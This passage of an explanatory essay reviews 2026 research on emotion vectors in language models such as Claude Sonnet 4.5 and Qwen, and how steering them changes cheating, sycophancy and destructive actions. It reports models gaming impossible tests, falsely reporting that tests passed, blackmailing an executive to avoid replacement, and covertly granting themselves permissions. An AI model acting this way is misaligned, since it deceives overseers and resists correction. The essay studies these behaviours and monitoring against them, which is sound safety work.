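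They also describe harm to people who never used the system. In one study they cite, conversations with sycophantic AI left users more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Some of the harm then falls on a partner or a colleague, whose feelings were not included in any reward. Another analysis they cite covered more than 391,000 messages and found sycophancy in over 70% of the chatbots' messages. It included only users who had suffered bad outcomes, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

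Much of this argument is conceptual, and slow changes in a person's emotional life are hard to measure. But it points to a gap in the simulated users' feedback, which ends with the conversation, after ten turns at most. The harms that worry Ifländer and colleagues build up over weeks or months, and may do so without any single reply that anybody would call wrong.

A supporter of richer feedback can argue that flattery is a reason to score momentary pleasure and considered approval separately. A flattering reply feels good at once, but the person may think less of it later. Separate scores would show this difference, which a single combined score hides.

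*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) makes a related proposal. It argues that standard training confuses relieving distress with being useful, and subtracts a penalty for echoing the user's emotional tone:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

The penalty is 0.05 when the similarity between the emotions in the message and the reply is 0.8, and zero when the similarity is below 0.3. These values are a theoretical starting point. The penalty measures tone, so a model could avoid it by calmly assuring a furious user that the quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

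Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether a separate feedback signal helps. In one experiment, they replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that did not know the user's hidden wish and had no instructions about agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still increased wrongful endorsement by 13 points among posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17 points under the emotion score. The rater could read how the user reacted, and its ratings correlated with the emotion score at 0.76. A separate signal based on the same reaction is likely to repeat most of the emotion score's errors.

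Measuring considered approval would require a different source of feedback. For example, someone who has quarrelled with their sister could rate a chatbot's advice immediately, and again a week later after talking to her. If the first rating is high and the second is low, the advice pleased the person but did not help. Adding the ratings together would hide this difference, so the developer would have to use the second rating as a limit or veto. Even then, a chatbot that convinced the person that the sister was to blame might get high ratings both times. The sister's own rating would be harder to influence because the chatbot never spoke to her.

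## Emotion representations inside a language model and their effect on cheating

Language models learn about emotions even if nobody gives them emotional feedback. They are trained mostly to predict human writing, and representing how an angry customer or a frightened character feels makes it easier to predict what that person will say next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Some of the representations they found influence how often the model cheats.

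The experiments can test whether a single good-to-bad scale captures the parts of emotion that affect behaviour, although the emotion representations are not rewards and the researchers did not train the model on them.

### A direction for each emotion

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a characteristic pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For every word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in total. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. The vector for an emotion e is

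vₑ = average for stories about e − average for all emotions

They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. The vector is active when the model's activations point in its direction.

To test whether a vector affects behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding some of the vector to its activations as it worked:

new activations = old activations + α × L × vₑ

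Here vₑ is rescaled to length 1, L is the typical length of activations in that layer, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. A negative α steers the model away from the emotion.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose became dangerous. In another version, where the user felt great and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was still more active after 8,000 mg than after 1,000 mg.

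The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the current or upcoming words, not a lasting mood, and they work the same way for the user, the assistant and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotional state even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It did well on test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they did not trust it.

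### Preferences mostly follow valence

The researchers next asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The model preferred activities that activated positive emotions. Across the 64 activities, Elo scores correlated with the activation of "blissful" (r = 0.71) and "hostile" (r = −0.74). To check for a causal effect, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%. Across 35 emotions, the original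 correlations predicted the effects of steering well (r = 0.85).

A single good-to-bad axis (valence) would explain most of this, but it explains less in later models. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, cites Anthropic's analysis of several models, in which task preferences correlated with valence at −0.14 to 0.22 and with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43.

### Cheating on impossible tests

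To study reward hacking, Sofroniew and colleagues used seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The model could admit that this was impossible or look for a trick. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total without adding them. One of the model's cheating solutions checked only ten numbers for even spacing before applying the formula, so it would give wrong answers for many other lists.

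In a transcript where the model cheated, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and it considered a shortcut, then less active once the shortcut passed the tests.

Steering showed that the "desperate" vector affected how often the model cheated. Across the seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% at a strength of −0.1, which strongly suppressed "desperate", to about 70% at +0.1. The 5% is therefore not the model's normal rate. Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect. The table also includes results for the list task alone and for a blackmail test, both at a strength of 0.05.

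| Steering | Cheating, seven tasks | Cheating, list task | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | about 70% | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | about 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | about 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | about 65% | 100% | 66% |

The emotional cause of the cheating did not always show in the model's writing. When the researchers steered it away from "calm", it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated just as readily on the list task, but its reasoning sounded composed.

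### Two negative emotions with opposite effects

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released model recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone. The baseline blackmail rate of 22% therefore does not apply to the released model. The paper reports this rate for one scenario, although Anthropic's summary gives it as the rate across a suite of scenarios.

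Steering with other emotions gave results that are hard to explain with a single axis. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both negative, but steering towards "desperate" and steering away from "nervous" both increased blackmail.

Steering towards desperation makes valence more negative and steering away from nervousness makes it more positive, but both increased blackmail. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" also move valence in opposite directions, and both reduced blackmail. If the chance of blackmail depended only on valence, the curve relating them would need several bends to fit all four results. Adding arousal would probably not help much, since desperation and nervousness are both agitated states.

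A better explanation may be that desperation concerns how few options remain, while nervousness concerns what could go wrong. In the transcripts, a model steered towards "desperate" wrote that it had only minutes left and that threatening the executive was its only chance. A model steered away from "nervous" sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. A reward that penalised every negative emotion equally might therefore remove some of the caution that stops a model from doing harm.

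Steering the model slightly towards "angry" increased blackmail, but when steered strongly, it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. The strongly steered model would therefore look safer than the slightly steered one if we counted only blackmail.

Valence is still the main dimension along which the vectors differ. Sofroniew and colleagues broke the variation among the 171 vectors into components. The first accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The remaining components accounted for 59%. These percentages depend on which emotion words the researchers chose, and they do not measure how much each component affects behaviour, so a small component could still distinguish nervousness from desperation in the model.

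Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues from psychology that valence and arousal are not enough to describe emotions. For example, guilt and shame can be equally unpleasant, but guilt concerns something a person did and shame concerns the whole person. The blackmail results are consistent with this argument, but they do not show that a model needs a separate reward for each emotion, since Claude learned to represent these distinctions from text without those rewards.

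### When calm makes a model worse

Making models calmer has a drawback. In Sofroniew and colleagues' sycophancy tests, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher. When one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model suggested coincidence and selective memory. The model steered towards "loving" told the user to paint with intention "instead of fearing your gift".

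Steering towards positive emotions also made a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, more destructive. Anthropic's system card for the model reports tests based on real coding sessions in which an earlier version had done things like deleting files without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think, and more likely to take the destructive action. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotions were more active just before destructive actions.

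So the emotion that prevents one kind of bad behaviour can encourage another. Calm may help when a model cannot pass an impossible test, while a little worry may help when it is about to delete somebody's work. This supports adjusting the balance of emotions to the situation, as Liu and colleagues' agent did with its priorities, more than raising or lowering any one emotion in every situation.

### Emotions or situations?

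Peiris doubts that emotions are the real cause. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector derived from stories about desperation will also capture what desperate characters have in common, such as having few options left. The model may be responding to that situation, with desperation as a rough label for it. In that case, steering works only to the extent that the label matches the situation.

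The destructive actions provide the strongest evidence for this. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" reduced them, much as paranoia did, although perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion. All of these vectors may just make the model treat its situation as risky. Another of Peiris's examples is weaker. While Mythos Preview worked on an impossible proof, "desperate" rose, then fell as "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose when the model presented a wrong answer. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

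Peiris proposes testing emotion vectors on two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task and made its estimate look less precise to avoid suspicion. Anthropic examined both with a method that does not start from a list of emotions, and found active patterns related to concealment and manipulation. It did not report whether the emotion vectors were active. If they were inactive, a monitor relying on them would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

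In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They collected 1,774 stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The instructions for writing the stories ruled out emotional words, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers used the difference between the two sets to get a vector for "task badness", then split it into a mood part, which overlapped with 53 emotion vectors, and a task part, which did not.

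The main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on a coding task with contradictory tests. Without steering, the model cheated 97% of the time. The researchers subtracted each vector at a strength of 0.25.

| Vector subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
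| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

The mood part worked much better than the task part. This result is hard to explain if emotions are just a rough label for the situation, but it doesn't rule out Peiris's explanation, because the 53 emotion vectors also come from stories in which emotions and situations occur together.

The result also complicates the case for several dimensions. The mood part is a broad blend of negative emotions. It is closest to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and opposed to "content", "calm" and "peaceful". It reduced cheating more than desperation did, so something close to a single good-to-bad axis may be enough for this behaviour in this model. The evidence for finer distinctions comes mainly from blackmail, which depends on more than pressure to finish a task.

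At twice the strength, subtracting task badness eliminated cheating, but it did so by damaging the model. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when the output showed that they had failed. It still solved an ordinary version of the task every time, so a check on solvable problems would not have revealed the damage.

### Results in other models

Other researchers have found similar vectors in much smaller models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main component's correlation with human ratings of valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude. The correlation for arousal was less reliable, reaching 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories but no more than 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. The number of dimensions found may therefore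 depend on the stories used. The study did not steer the models, so it could not test whether the vectors affected behaviour.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The target emotion changed in the expected direction in all of them. This is much weaker evidence than a change in cheating, since adding an emotion vector should strengthen the intended emotion.

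Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that subtracting a task badness vector reduced cheating on some tasks but not others. In Gemma-4-31B, it lowered cheating on an impossible task from 42% to 20%, but had no effect on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work and the instructions did not clearly forbid copying. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating.

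Training also seems to affect whether a model acts on valence. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the same text back through each model, steering it towards a positive or negative state only while it processed the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. Five of seven models clearly tended to choose the zone associated with the more positive state, although the text was identical in every condition.

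Berg and Kaiser compared OLMo-2 models from different stages of training. The effect was almost absent in the version trained only to predict text, and appeared mainly during training on preferences between answers. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that Claude's emotion vectors come largely from human text, because a model can learn to represent good and bad states from text and only later learn to base its choices on them. Berg and Kaiser also describe work by Andy Han and others, who compared a model's activations after reward and after punishment in a neutral task. The resulting vectors lined up with positive and negative emotions. An ordinary scalar reward may therefore use a valence axis that the model already has.

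None of this shows that the models feel anything. Zare accepts that emotion vectors affect what a model does, but argues that a full emotion would also coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, steering shifted the model's predictions of which zone a stranger would choose as much as it shifted the model's own choice. The models seem to have stored the valence as a fact about the place, not as a memory of how they had felt there.

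### Monitoring, calmer data and the risk of concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor a model's emotion vectors while it works. If the "desperate" or "angry" vector became very active, the system could check the output more carefully or alert a person. Because desperation can precede many kinds of misbehaviour, developers would not need to list them all beforehand.

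The results from Qwen suggest that such a monitor would be useful but would give many false alarms. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it did not. When a cheating run was paired with an honest one, task badness rose more in the cheating run about 77% of the time. But 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which the model typically cheated. A monitor should therefore measure the rise within a run rather than apply a fixed limit. Even this would not work well for GPT-OSS, in which task badness was about as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated.

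Because the vectors come largely from human writing, Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest adding more examples to the training text of people, and perhaps AI systems, who stay composed under pressure and are warm without being flattering. They did not test this.

They are wary of penalising a model for expressing negative emotions, though this is the more obvious approach. The model might keep the underlying representations and learn to hide them, and this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They did not train a model this way, so this is a prediction. However, the desperate model's reasoning was composed even when it cheated, which shows that a calm tone does not guarantee a calm internal state. A reward based on tone could therefore easily miss the problem.

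A developer could instead penalise activity of the "desperate" vector. This penalty would be an affect-like training signal based on the model's internal state, like the rewards that Byrnes hopes will work better than those based on behaviour alone. None of the experiments described here tried this. A model could reduce the penalty by handling failure better, but it could also do so by failing to detect its failures, as happened with Qwen under strong steering. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore recommend testing any distress-reducing method on tasks where the model must detect its own failures to succeed.
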